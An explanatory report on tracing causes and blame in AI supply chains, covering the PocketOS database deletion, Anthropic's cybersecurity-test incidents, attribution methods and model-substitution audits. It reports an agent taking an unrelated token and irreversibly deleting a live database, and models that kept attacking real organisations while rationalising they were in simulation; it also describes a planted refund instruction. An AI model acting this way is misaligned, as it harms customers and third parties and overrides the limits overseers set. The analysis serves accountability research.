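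Risk assessments suffer most, because a proper one requires knowing both how one party built the model and how another uses it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that often no single party knows both, and they are sceptical of rules that rely on such assessments. Record-keeping also suffers, because a supplier that doesn't know who may later demand an explanation doesn't know which records to keep.

They suggest tracking the flow of data between companies, and having suppliers ask customers what they intend to do with a service, as banks do. Asking customers reveals only one or two steps of the chain, and neither measure is a finished proposal. The horizon is inferred from how cloud services and contracts work, rather than measured by checking how far real companies can see. Cen and colleagues describe it as limited visibility beyond a company's contractual partners, which suggests that better contracts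 could move it. But seeing further along the chain wouldn't give a company control over it. Even if the agency learned the host's name, it couldn't stop the host from switching models.

### Engineers who looked up or down the chain

People who work in these chains tend to see themselves as responsible only for their own part. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers and researchers on four continents. The interviewees came from eight companies, from start-ups to multinationals, as well as three universities and six open-source projects. They regularly acknowledged that AI could do harm, but often thought it was the job of the previous or next person in the chain to deal with it.

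One engineer, whose work was far from any final product, compared it to making pipe-producing equipment that a customer then used to make gun barrels, and said, "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." Another, who had built a translation demonstration from existing parts, didn't take full responsibility for the underlying framework. He expected the next engineer to know about bias and said that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". A technical lead at a firm making virtual-reality software for defence clients was closer to the users, but was glad that programme managers dealt with them. The lead also worried that depending on Facebook's headsets put the firm's "foundation on sand".

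Widder and Nafus didn't take these remarks for excuses. The translation engineer seemed to be stating a fact, and had apologised at the start for having so little to say about ethics. Widder and Nafus blame modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can use without knowing what is inside. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but they explain in their summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that it also breaks up the knowledge anyone would need to feel responsible. Checklists on which each engineer must foresee every use require a view of the whole system that no engineer has. Widder and Nafus would rather strengthen the working relationships between neighbours in the chain.

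The interviews predate the current wave of chatbots and agents, and the researchers found participants partly through their own contacts, so the study doesn't show how common these attitudes are. The engineers may also have had more power than they believed. The translation engineer, for example, could have checked the framework for problems or chosen another one.

### PocketOS: four companies and one deletion

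PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. In April 2026 it was using the coding tool Cursor with an agent that ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the cloud company Railway hosted its data. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where developers try out changes, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It searched for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. It used the token to send Railway a command to delete a storage volume, which held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

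Reports put the event on either 24 or 25 April. Crane's Saturday post points to the 24th, because it places the deletion on Friday afternoon, one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April.

The entries below come from Crane's post and Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab. The third column is partly inferred from what each company operates.

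| Company | What it controlled | What only it could see | What it changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Where it kept the token; its own rules for the agent; whether it kept copies of its data elsewhere | Why it had created the token | Restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt recent bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails |
| Cursor | The agent's standing instructions; its tools and approval steps | How its safeguards handled the command | Neither account reports a change |
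| Anthropic | The training of the model | How it had trained the model | Neither account reports a change |
| Railway | What each token could do; how deletion worked; the backups | Its offsite backups, and whether it could restore from them | Recovered the data; delayed deletions by 48 hours; promised to make token permissions clearer |

The two accounts differ on three points. On tokens, Crane writes that Railway had no way to restrict them by operation, environment or resource, so a token made for managing web domains could delete anything. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds of token, including ones for a single project or environment, and says PocketOS's token had the widest access available. He concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious and steered people towards too much access. Both may be partly right, because restricting a token to one environment is different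 from restricting it to one operation. The only option Abdelwahab describes as having granular permissions is a login system for third-party apps. If PocketOS's domains belonged to its live environment, a token restricted to that environment might still have been able to delete the volume.

Crane quotes a statement in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. Abdelwahab replies that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, whether or not the customer has set up backups. The old deletion route had made the customer's backups look unavailable on screen.

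The accounts disagree about recovery mostly because they were written at different times. When Crane wrote, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway couldn't say whether recovery was possible. Abdelwahab wrote later, when the customer had all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) relied on Crane's post and described the destruction as irretrievable. It was wrong about the outcome because Railway, the only company that could see the offsite copies, hadn't yet given an answer.

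Any one of several changes would have prevented the deletion. PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach. Railway could have issued a token that worked only for domains, or required a confirmation that an agent couldn't supply. Cursor's software could have blocked the command, or the model could have stopped to ask. The deletion therefore had several causes, and putting numbers on their shares requires a further method. Railway's new 48-hour delay wouldn't have stopped the agent from sending the command, but PocketOS could have undone the deletion before its customers arrived to collect their cars.

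Crane calls the event a failure by Cursor and Railway and of the backup design, and puts off discussing the model's part. Crane says little about PocketOS's decision to keep a powerful token in a file the agent could read, except that the company didn't know the token's power. PocketOS therefore had control over the token without visibility into what it could do. Abdelwahab stresses that the agent bypassed protections Railway had already built, though he also admits faults in the platform. According to Crane, Railway's chief executive first replied that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Abdelwahab explains that the interface had always carried out such commands immediately. Like Widder and Nafus's engineers, each side looked mainly to someone else's part for the explanation, although both had an obvious interest in doing so.

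Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, in which it listed the rules it had broken. The model wrote this text after the event because Crane asked it to explain itself, so it is weak evidence of why the agent sent the command. The text quotes a rule against destructive commands, but the quoted wording is about git, a tool for managing versions of code, and not about databases. The last column of the table shows that Railway changed the most. This means that Railway could protect all its customers with one change, but it doesn't show that Railway was the main cause.

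### A misconfigured test and the model's own conduct

Anthropic's investigation of test incidents offers better evidence about causes, because the company could rerun its models with altered inputs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In three incidents, a Claude model meant to attack a practice target reached the internet and got into a real organisation's systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, which dated from January.

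Irregular, a security firm, built the test environment. Anthropic supplied the models and wrote the prompt, which stated that the models had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left access open, and neither company knew until the review in July. Anthropic attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt set no limits on where the models could look. In one exercise, Irregular gave its fictional target a name that matched a real website.

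On 30 July Anthropic concluded that this was closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their disposition to behave as intended. The models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. On 9 September Anthropic revised its assessment, finding that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way, favouring whatever justified carrying on. It also regretted having used the models' written reasoning to make such strong claims in July about what they believed.

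The new conclusion rests partly on experiments. Researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence available to them. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence showed unambiguously that it was on the real internet. In a simulated copy of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. All three ran in the same environment, so the difference came from the model.

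The incidents required both an open connection and a model that kept attacking. Anthropic believes that none of them would have occurred in a properly isolated environment, and a model that had stopped in time would have done no damage through the open connection. The evidence for the model's part is less clear. An unreleased research model stopped once it recognised that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns, so its stopping may have been luck. Anthropic is also unsure how well results from a simulation apply to real systems.

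A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, helps to separate the two causes. The testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A model can therefore behave this way without any misconfiguration, as long as it has access.

Anthropic held transcripts that showed the intrusions, the earliest from January, but didn't find them until July and August. Its first search missed some of the transcripts with internet access, and a later one covered about 481 million transcripts. A rule that a company must keep logs doesn't ensure that anyone reads them.

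Irregular could see that the same problem had affected several of its clients, which no single client could see. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from OpenAI and Meta had also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Martin's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026) reports that on 7 August Irregular called the three companies' cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but declined to say whether other clients were affected. Google was also affected, and its case became public in September. Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) reports Irregular's statement that it had told all four companies in late July. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) explains that Google had judged that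 the May intrusions didn't require public disclosure.

Anthropic says it notified Irregular on 27 July, while Irregular says it told the AI companies. Both can be true if each passed on what it had found, but the statements don't show who knew about each incident first.

Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That settles who will answer for the problems and repair them, but the listed causes also include Irregular's environment. Irregular stressed that no model had broken out of a secure environment. It has since cut off internet access for the models it tests, according to Semafor's source. The two companies could disagree about how much each had caused and still both fix what they controlled.

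### Where blame goes when the AI system can't take it

Outsiders can also blame the AI system itself. Courts can't make it pay, so somebody else has to take on whatever share of the fault people would give it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors to find out who that would be. Each read two of four invented cases, such as one in which an AI system deletes business data, and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the person using it and the AI system. The researchers then explained that the AI system wasn't a legal person and couldn't bear fault, and asked the participants to divide the fault again among the other three.

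Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some of the fault at least once. Some saw it as acting on its own. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting the data without asking, and thought the deploying company hadn't been directly involved. Another gave it 35% but said it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it to.

How much blame then moved to victims and users depends on the baseline. Three participants had first given the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI system 15%. If the deployer takes over the AI system's whole share, the victim has 10%, the deployer 55% and the user 35%. If the three keep their relative shares, the victim has about 12%, the deployer 47% and the user 41%. One participant chose the first division and another the second. The third gave the victim 25%, the deployer 30% and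 the user 45%, which more than doubled the victim's original share and reduced the deployer's.

Blame moved to the victim, the user or both in 71 of 97 answers (73%) when measured against the first baseline, and in 26 of 95 (27%) when measured against the second. The higher figure depends on the view that the deployer should take all the blame, so the lower one is better evidence that people actively redirected it. Even the lower figure may be too high, because Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group that answered twice without any other change, and some people would have changed their numbers anyway.

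The study also tested whether people assign blame according to something like the distinctions above. Participants judged whether each party had contributed to the harm, had a duty to prevent it and had been able to prevent it, which roughly correspond to cause, responsibility and control. Among parties that had contributed unintentionally, those with more of the other two factors received at least as large a share of the fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. But parties with identical factors received shares within ten percentage points of each other in only 37% of comparisons, against 27% at random. Participants' own judgements largely matched how they ranked the parties by blame, but did little to determine the exact percentages.

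Nguyen and colleagues treated the developer and the deployer as one party, reasoning that such companies can settle their shares of responsibility by contract. Their results therefore can't show how people would divide blame among the city's agency, vendor, host and developer. The results are still relevant to the resident because she is both the user and the victim. These were different people in the experiment, but in her case blame that moved to either would fall on her.

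## Tracing a behaviour to the component that caused it

The search, the word limit, the output filter or the host's new model version could explain why the deadline is missing from the answer. An investigator can test each one by changing only that component and asking the resident's question again. If the deadline now appears, that component made the difference. This method is called *counterfactual attribution*. Anthropic used it when it restarted its models from points in old transcripts and changed the evidence they were shown.

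A single rerun proves little because a language model's output is partly random, so it may include the deadline in one run and omit it in the next. The investigator therefore has to compare how often the deadline is missing with and without the change.

### Save, change, rerun, compare

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, sets out a procedure for agents:

1. Restore the state just before the step under suspicion. This means everything the model had in front of it, including the system prompt, the descriptions of its tools and the whole message history.
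2. Change one thing. The investigator can redo the same decision, force a different action, replace the result that a tool returned, edit the history or swap the model.
3. Let the system carry on by itself from there, many times over.
4. Score every outcome, and compare the share of bad ones with the share without the change.

In the city's case, the vendor could restore the resident's request as it stood just before it went to the host, then run it 100 times with the 120-word limit and 100 times without it. If the deadline is missing from 60 replies with the limit and 5 without it, the limit caused most of the omissions. The length of the passage in the agency's documents may also have contributed, since a shorter one might have left room for the deadline within 120 words.

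Agents complicate tracing because redoing an early step means redoing every step after it. Shah's example is a customer-support agent that reads a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides on the refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. Redoing the lookup changes the outcome in some reruns, but only because the agent then makes its decision again. Shah therefore blames the last step where a redo still changes the outcome, which here is the decision.

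Shah has tested the method only on artificial cases with known answers, using simulated tools. The city's vendor would need simulated tools too, because each rerun against the real booking system could cancel an appointment.

### Two changes that do little harm alone

Components can also cause a failure jointly. Suppose the assistant normally gets 2% of answers about benefits wrong. The vendor then introduces a new prompt that tells the model to rely on the best-matching passage instead of comparing several. Meanwhile the agency has left last year's rules in its document store. The error rates for the four combinations are:

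| | Current documents only | Outdated documents in the store |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 2% | 6% |
| New prompt | 3% | 20% |

With both changes in place, the error rate is 20%, which is 18 points above normal. Restoring the old prompt lowers it to 6%, so the prompt seems to account for 14 points. Removing the outdated documents instead lowers it to 3%, so they seem to account for 17. Each change seems to explain most of the increase, but the two figures add up to 31 points, more than the total increase of 18.

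Starting from the normal system gives the opposite problem. The new prompt alone adds 1 point and the outdated documents alone add 4, which leaves 13 points that come from the interaction between them. Relying on the best match does much damage only when that match may be out of date. A vendor that tested its prompt on current documents would truthfully report a 1-point increase and miss the other 13.

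The *Shapley value* is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. To calculate it, add the components one at a time, in every possible order, and give each component the average change it makes when it joins:

- Prompt: (1 + 14) / 2 = 7.5 points
- Documents: (4 + 17) / 2 = 10.5 points

Each component's share is its effect on its own (1 or 4 points) plus half of the interaction, and the shares add up to 18. Shah uses the same rule for an agent's steps, and tested it on an artificial case in which the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. Those steps received shares of 0.44 and 0.45, against an exact total of 0.91, and an irrelevant third step received about zero.

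If the vendor and the agency had agreed to share the cost of joint failures according to measured effects, this would be a reasonable way to divide it. The shares always add up to the total, components with identical effects get identical shares, and a component that never changes the outcome gets nothing. But no experiment shows that each side caused half of the interaction. The equal split follows from treating the two components alike, and it depends on how the investigator counts them. Suppose the outdated documents are two pages that do harm only when both are out of date. Counting them as two components assigns them two thirds of the interaction and reduces the vendor's share from 7.5 points to about 5.3, although the system has not changed.

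The shares also depend on what each party could have done instead. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of two self-driving cars that crash at a snowy junction because neither brakes. Had they braked, the first car would have failed to stop 20% of the time and the second 60%. If both had braked, the chance of a crash would have been 12%, which is 88 percentage points lower. The first car is assigned 64 of those points and the second 24, because the first had the better chance of stopping. In the city's case, the vendor's share of 7.5 points assumes that its alternative was its old prompt. If the vendor could have written a prompt that kept errors at 4% with outdated documents and 2% without them, its share would be 8.5 points.

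Mu and Najib don't claim to formalise moral responsibility, and the city shouldn't treat such figures as measures of legal liability either. Liability might depend on whether the vendor had promised to test new prompts on the agency's own documents. The shares describe a change in the error rate, so they can't be used to determine whose fault an individual resident's wrong answer was. The four original percentages are more useful for deciding what to repair, because they show that cleaning up the documents alone would reduce the error rate to 3%.

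Measuring all four requires being able to change both the prompt and the documents, and it takes many questions. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, an investigator needs about 90 questions for each version of the system to tell 6% from 20%, and about 3,800 to tell 2% from 3%. Ten components have 1,024 combinations. Shah avoids running them all by sampling the orders at random, which widens the margins of error.

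### Models that read transcripts

Reading the record of a failed run and naming a cause takes much less work, and researchers have tried giving this job to language models. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that a label based on a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. A reader of the city's transcripts would find the outdated rules in many wrong answers, but also in many right ones.

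Researchers have used standard collections of failed runs to measure how often such readers agree with a known answer. Agent-level accuracy is the share of runs in which the model names the right agent, and step-level accuracy is the share in which it finds the exact step. The Who&When benchmark of 2025 contains 184 failures in multi-agent systems, labelled by people. The original step-level accuracy on its two parts was only 25.5% and 8.8%.

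Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Claude Opus 5 on Who&When transcripts. On short runs, which averaged nine steps, the model named the right agent in 66.7% of cases and the right step in 50.8%. On long runs, which averaged 29 steps, it named the right agent in 82.1% and the right step in 35.7%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 63 short and 28 long runs, so one long run would change either long-run score by more than three points.

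Zheng and colleagues also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal activity of small open models. A probe on one 7-billion-parameter model identified the right step in 47.6% of the short runs, while the model itself was right in 14.3% at best when asked. Some of that gain may come from training the probes on labelled runs from the same benchmark.

*Who&When Pro*, a successor from 2026, has 12,326 failed runs. Each one replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then adds one injected failure, so the point where it went wrong is known without relying on annotators' opinions. Models find these errors far more easily. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave GLM-5.2 whole transcripts from both benchmarks, and the model found the exact step in 17.9% of the Who&When runs and in 69.7% of 300 text runs from Who&When Pro. The *DeFA* method first maps which steps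 used information from earlier ones, then follows suspected errors forward. With the same model, it found the exact step in 52.7% and 80.3% of runs, and the right agent in 72.3% and 85.4%.

An injected error may be easier to find because it reads differently from the text around it. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a word-based classifier that scores one step at a time, so it can't check a step against the rest of the run. It still found the injected error in every run from ALFAgent, one of the agent systems in the Who&When Pro benchmark, and in 95.2% of runs from another. ALFAgent's written reasoning also stops at the injected error in almost every run, so the error can be located without reading the text. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored only 56% to 59% on ALFAgent's runs, and further tests indicated that they weren't using this clue. Xu and Gao also fine-tuned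 models on the benchmark's labels. These models scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added reasoning after the error.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on the collections they tested. They also replayed 596 failures of customer-service agents and found a step that made success impossible in only 66. In most of the others, the agent had stopped or handed the customer over to a human while it could still have finished the task. The benchmark's labels put the error near the end of such runs by convention. Failing to mention a deadline is also an omission, so there may be no single faulty step for an investigator to name.

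### How much of the record the investigator sees

The city and its suppliers each see a different part of the record, which affects how well they can investigate a failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured this effect with TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failed runs from three agent systems. The records of these runs include each component's inputs and outputs. The figures below are for a model that could search the record and had the correct answer to the task.

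| What the investigator has | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of every component | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and configuration, but no inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs, but no configuration | 57% | 23% |
| The complete record | 66% | 30% |
| The complete record and the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

Chen and colleagues describe the rise from 17% to 30% as a 76% improvement, which is a relative figure. Missing information hindered the search for the right component less, perhaps because the outputs already show much of what each component did. Chen and colleagues also judged that at least 21% of the original Who&When failures were ones developers couldn't reliably attribute from outputs alone.

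The agency has only the final reply, which is less evidence than any investigator in the table has. The vendor comes closest to having the complete record.

The labels in these benchmarks also depend on judgements about what each agent should have done. If one agent invents a fact and another agent whose job is to check facts misses it, TraceElephant attributes the failure to the checker. Who&When labels the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed, which could be the invented fact. If the developer's model omitted a deadline and the vendor's review step should have caught the omission, the two rules could attribute the same failure to different companies.

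### Checking a diagnosis by acting on it

A diagnosis is more convincing if acting on it repairs the run. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) applies this principle in a benchmark set in the simulated back office of an online shop. A small model fails at a task such as working out a customer's compensation for late deliveries. A stronger model reads the record, picks one step and proposes one replacement action. The researchers then run the small model five times from the state just before that step, with the replacement action in place of the original. From the success rate of these runs, they subtract the success rate of five more runs that repeat the original action at the same step.

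This subtraction matters because agents sometimes recover by luck. Reruns from a randomly chosen step succeeded 27.7% of the time with no correction. The best of 13 current models improved the success rate by 51.3 points over its comparison runs, though none of the differences between the models was statistically reliable. Of the 62 failures, there were 5 that no model could repair. When Canale and Soulis gave the same records to one model twice, it picked the same step in only 74% of cases.

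One failed run ended with an e-mail to a customer that didn't meet the task's requirements. Nine models each proposed a new e-mail at step 43. With each new e-mail, four or five out of five continuations succeeded, compared with one out of five with the original. Two other models changed step 34 so that the agent looked up a particular order. Three out of five continuations then succeeded, compared with none when step 34 was left unchanged. Another model changed a refund amount at step 42, which made things worse. Steps 34 and 43 both pass the counterfactual test, so it makes little sense to ask which of them was *the* cause.

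Canale and Soulis accept that the best place for a repair may not be where the failure began. The city's vendor could add the deadline to every reply after the filter had run. This would fix the omission whichever component caused it, but the agency would not learn from the fix which one did.

*Verifying the Verifiers*, also from 2026, examines a coarser question, closer to the city's, of whether the agent failed or the task it received was defective. Its best investigator, a model that could run code and tests in an isolated environment, scored 0.833 for agreement with human judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Human annotators scored 0.929 among themselves. Weaker models too often attributed failures to the task, a bias that would favour a supplier whose own model did the investigating.

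### Copies that do not replay exactly

All these methods assume that a restored copy behaves like the original, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp want investigators to measure whether it does. Under their proposed standard, anyone who claims that something in an agent's history caused a failure should rerun the same agent from the same saved state with only that part of the history changed, or use an estimate validated against such reruns. They should also provide a *replay certificate*, a measured rate at which unaltered restored copies agree with a reference run.

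Their own experiment shows that a restored copy can match the saved data exactly and still behave differently from the live run. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tool calls failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. The restored copies had the same digital fingerprints as the saved data, but they behaved differently from the live run in 9 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one. The saved data did not record the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so different calls failed in the copies. Restoring that position as well removed every difference.

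Five copies of each state agreed with one another in all 24 cases, so an investigator who compared only the copies would have found nothing wrong. The consequences were slight, and the final grade never changed. The experiment used no language model, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp haven't yet measured whether such differences would alter a model's behaviour.

Models that run on someone else's computers are harder to replay. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A host processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in the group can affect the order of the additions. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in the total can change which one the model picks, and so change the rest of the reply. Shah adds that some current models don't let customers turn down the randomness.

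Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent a few requests to a hosted model, using identical text and the same random seed (the starting number for the model's random choices). None of the four comparable replies matched the original, whereas all 34 matched on a system they controlled. The sample is small, and the host may have ignored the seed.

The vendor can still compare large groups of replies, since this only requires the overall pattern to stay the same. But if the host changes the model between groups, the vendor will attribute the effect of that change to whatever it was testing. Alternating between the two versions being tested reduces that risk. Identifying which model answered is a separate problem.

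A saved state has another limit when agents act on the world. Suppose the assistant cancelled an appointment by mistake. If the investigator edits the mistake out of the message history, the appointment is still cancelled, so the rerun shows only how the model responds to a different account of events. To learn what effect the cancellation itself had, the investigator has to go back to a point before it.

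### When the cause lies in the training

If reruns point to the model, the developer may want to know which part of its training was responsible. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate how the model would behave if one stage of training had never taken place. It uses records of how the training changed the model, which avoids the expense of retraining without that stage. When the researchers checked their estimates against real retraining, the two correlated at between 0.86 and 0.98, depending on the stage, for a fine-tuned language model that detects toxic comments, and at between 0.55 and 0.84 for a classifier of faces.

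The possible error grows exponentially with the amount of training that follows a stage, so the earliest stages are the hardest to assess. If the city's vendor fine-tuned the developer's model, the vendor's contribution would be easier to measure than the developer's because it came later. The method also needs detailed training records, which normally only the company doing the training has. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it works for very large models.

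### Three faults in Claude Code

In March 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, began to complain that it had got worse. Anthropic trains the model, runs it and writes the software around it, so the company could inspect and change every part. In April it published its own account of its mistakes, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces the complaints to three separate changes.

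| Change | Made | Undone or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April |

The March 4 change lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the screen seem frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the medium setting was slightly less capable and much faster. Users noticed the difference, and most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. The company eventually decided that it had made the wrong tradeoff.

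The 26 March change was meant to make it cheaper and faster to resume a session after an hour's break, by deleting the model's earlier reasoning once. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the model kept working without the record of why it had made its choices. Users saw repetition and odd decisions. Anthropic believes the bug also used up their allowances faster, because the software could no longer reuse stored text.

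On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final replies, unless the task needed more. This is much like the agency's 120-word setting. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. Anthropic then used counterfactual attribution, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each on a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop from the line for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't report how many tests it ran or how much the scores vary by chance, so the 3% is modest evidence by itself. But removing the line had almost no downside, and Anthropic did so immediately. It also says that the line caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, which makes this a case of interaction.

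Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March. The changes reached different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline, and at first the company couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. Internal use and testing didn't reproduce the problems. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the software displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Finding and confirming the cause of this one bug took more than a week.

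Some of the tracing went faster because one company owned all the parts. Anthropic could immediately confirm that its service for outside developers was unaffected, which pointed to the software around the model. It later gave the faulty code to Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 for review, along with the other code needed to understand it, and only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

The bug arose where Claude Code's handling of past messages met the service that runs the model. If separate firms had owned these parts, as the vendor and the host do in the city's chain, perhaps nobody could have reviewed the code on both sides. Either firm might have controlled the reasoning setting, and the word limit might have been an option in the agency's menu. Residents would have complained to the agency, but the dates of the changes would have been in the vendor's and the host's records.

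The agency could at least ask the assistant the same questions every day and note when the answers got worse. It could then compare that date with its suppliers' records of changes, if it could obtain them, but it would still need the vendor or the host to undo a change and run the questions again.

Undoing changes one firm at a time can also mislead. From 26 March to 7 April, two of the Claude Code faults, the lower reasoning effort and the memory bug, were active together. Anthropic restored the higher reasoning effort on 7 April, but the memory bug continued for another three days. A firm that knew only about its own setting might have seen the complaints continue, concluded that the lower setting was harmless and returned to it.

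## Establishing which model and configuration actually ran

The vendor's reruns with and without the 120-word limit are a fair comparison only if the same model wrote both sets of replies. The host's invoice lists one model throughout, but one name can cover many configurations that behave differently. The host may also be running a different, possibly cheaper, model than the one it names, a practice researchers call *model substitution*.

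### What a model's name leaves open

A company can replace a model without changing the name it is offered under. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4, whose accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months on one widely cited test. Customers had no public list of changes and no way to go back to the earlier version.

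The host can also store the model's internal numbers less precisely, a step called *quantization*. A copy with 4 bits per number needs about a quarter of the memory of one with 16, but it may be less accurate. The host picks default sampling settings, which govern how the software chooses each word from the model's candidates. The *temperature*, for example, sets how readily it picks an unlikely word, and penalties discourage words that have already appeared. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that hosts usually don't document these choices, and that the developer of the open model Qwen applies such a penalty on its own service.

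Large hosts also use a gateway whose rules determine which version of a model gets each request. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that changing these rules can redirect traffic to another version without any change to the model files. Rounding also varies with the software that runs the model.

These differences are large enough to measure. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, 2026) compared hosts that offered the same open model and could tell them apart in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute the differences to quantization and the hosts' serving software.

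Some sellers also substitute a different model for the one they advertise. The same paper cites a study of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. One service sold as GPT-5 behaved like GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and about 46% of the services failed an identity check. That figure is weak evidence about established cloud hosts with public contracts.

### Testing from outside

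A customer who sees only text can still test a host by comparing its replies with those of a copy known to be genuine. Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed this in 2024 as *model equality testing*. The tester sends the same prompts several times to the host and to the genuine copy, and measures how much the two sets of replies differ, character by character. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the replies between the two sets hundreds of times and counts how often the shuffled sets differ as much. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), Zhu, Ye and colleagues ran the test with 100 requests, 10 for each of 10 prompts.

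Comparing characters makes the test sensitive to trivial differences. It flagged one host's copy of the model Mistral in every trial because the host's software dropped the space at the start of each reply. Once the researchers restored it, the detection rate fell to 21%. Zhu and colleagues also warn that a dishonest host could recognise unusual test prompts and answer them with the genuine model.

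Their own method, the *rank-based uniformity test*, sends 100 ordinary prompts to the host, once each. The tester's genuine copy of the model answers each prompt 100 times, giving 10,000 local replies. The test scores each reply by how far down its words appear in the genuine model's ranked list of likely next words. If the host runs the same model, its reply's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the scores of the 100 local replies to that prompt, so the ranks across all prompts should spread evenly. If they bunch together, the host's model or settings are different.

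How well the test works depends on the size of the change. Zhu and colleagues averaged the detection rate over every possible share of substituted traffic, from none to all. For three small models, the average was between 39% and 64% for 4-bit copies and between 5% and 13% for 8-bit copies. The test is set to flag an honest host about 5% of the time, so the lowest 8-bit result is no better than the false alarm rate. Hidden instructions that switch off a model's safety rules were much easier to detect, at 86% to 90%. The tester has to run the genuine model locally, so the method works only for open models.

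IRIS, a method that Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026, can test a closed model because it needs only a trusted service as its reference. The tester asks both the trusted service and the one being tested for random digits or strings. Language models are bad at producing random output, and their biases differ, so one might favour the digit 7 while another avoids repeating a digit. A classifier uses 179 features of these strings to score how untypical each reply is of the genuine model. If the score passes a set threshold, the reply counts as a *tell*.

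The tester can work out in advance how many requests to send. Let ε be the share of requests that the host diverts to a cheaper model, *q* the chance that a diverted reply is a tell, and δ the chance of missing the substitution that the tester is willing to accept. Each request produces a tell with a probability of at least ε*q*. The chance of seeing none in *m* requests is therefore at most (1 − ε*q*) to the power *m*, which is in turn no more than e to the power −ε*qm*. Setting this last expression equal to δ gives the number of requests needed:

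*m*\* = ln(1/δ) / (ε*q*)

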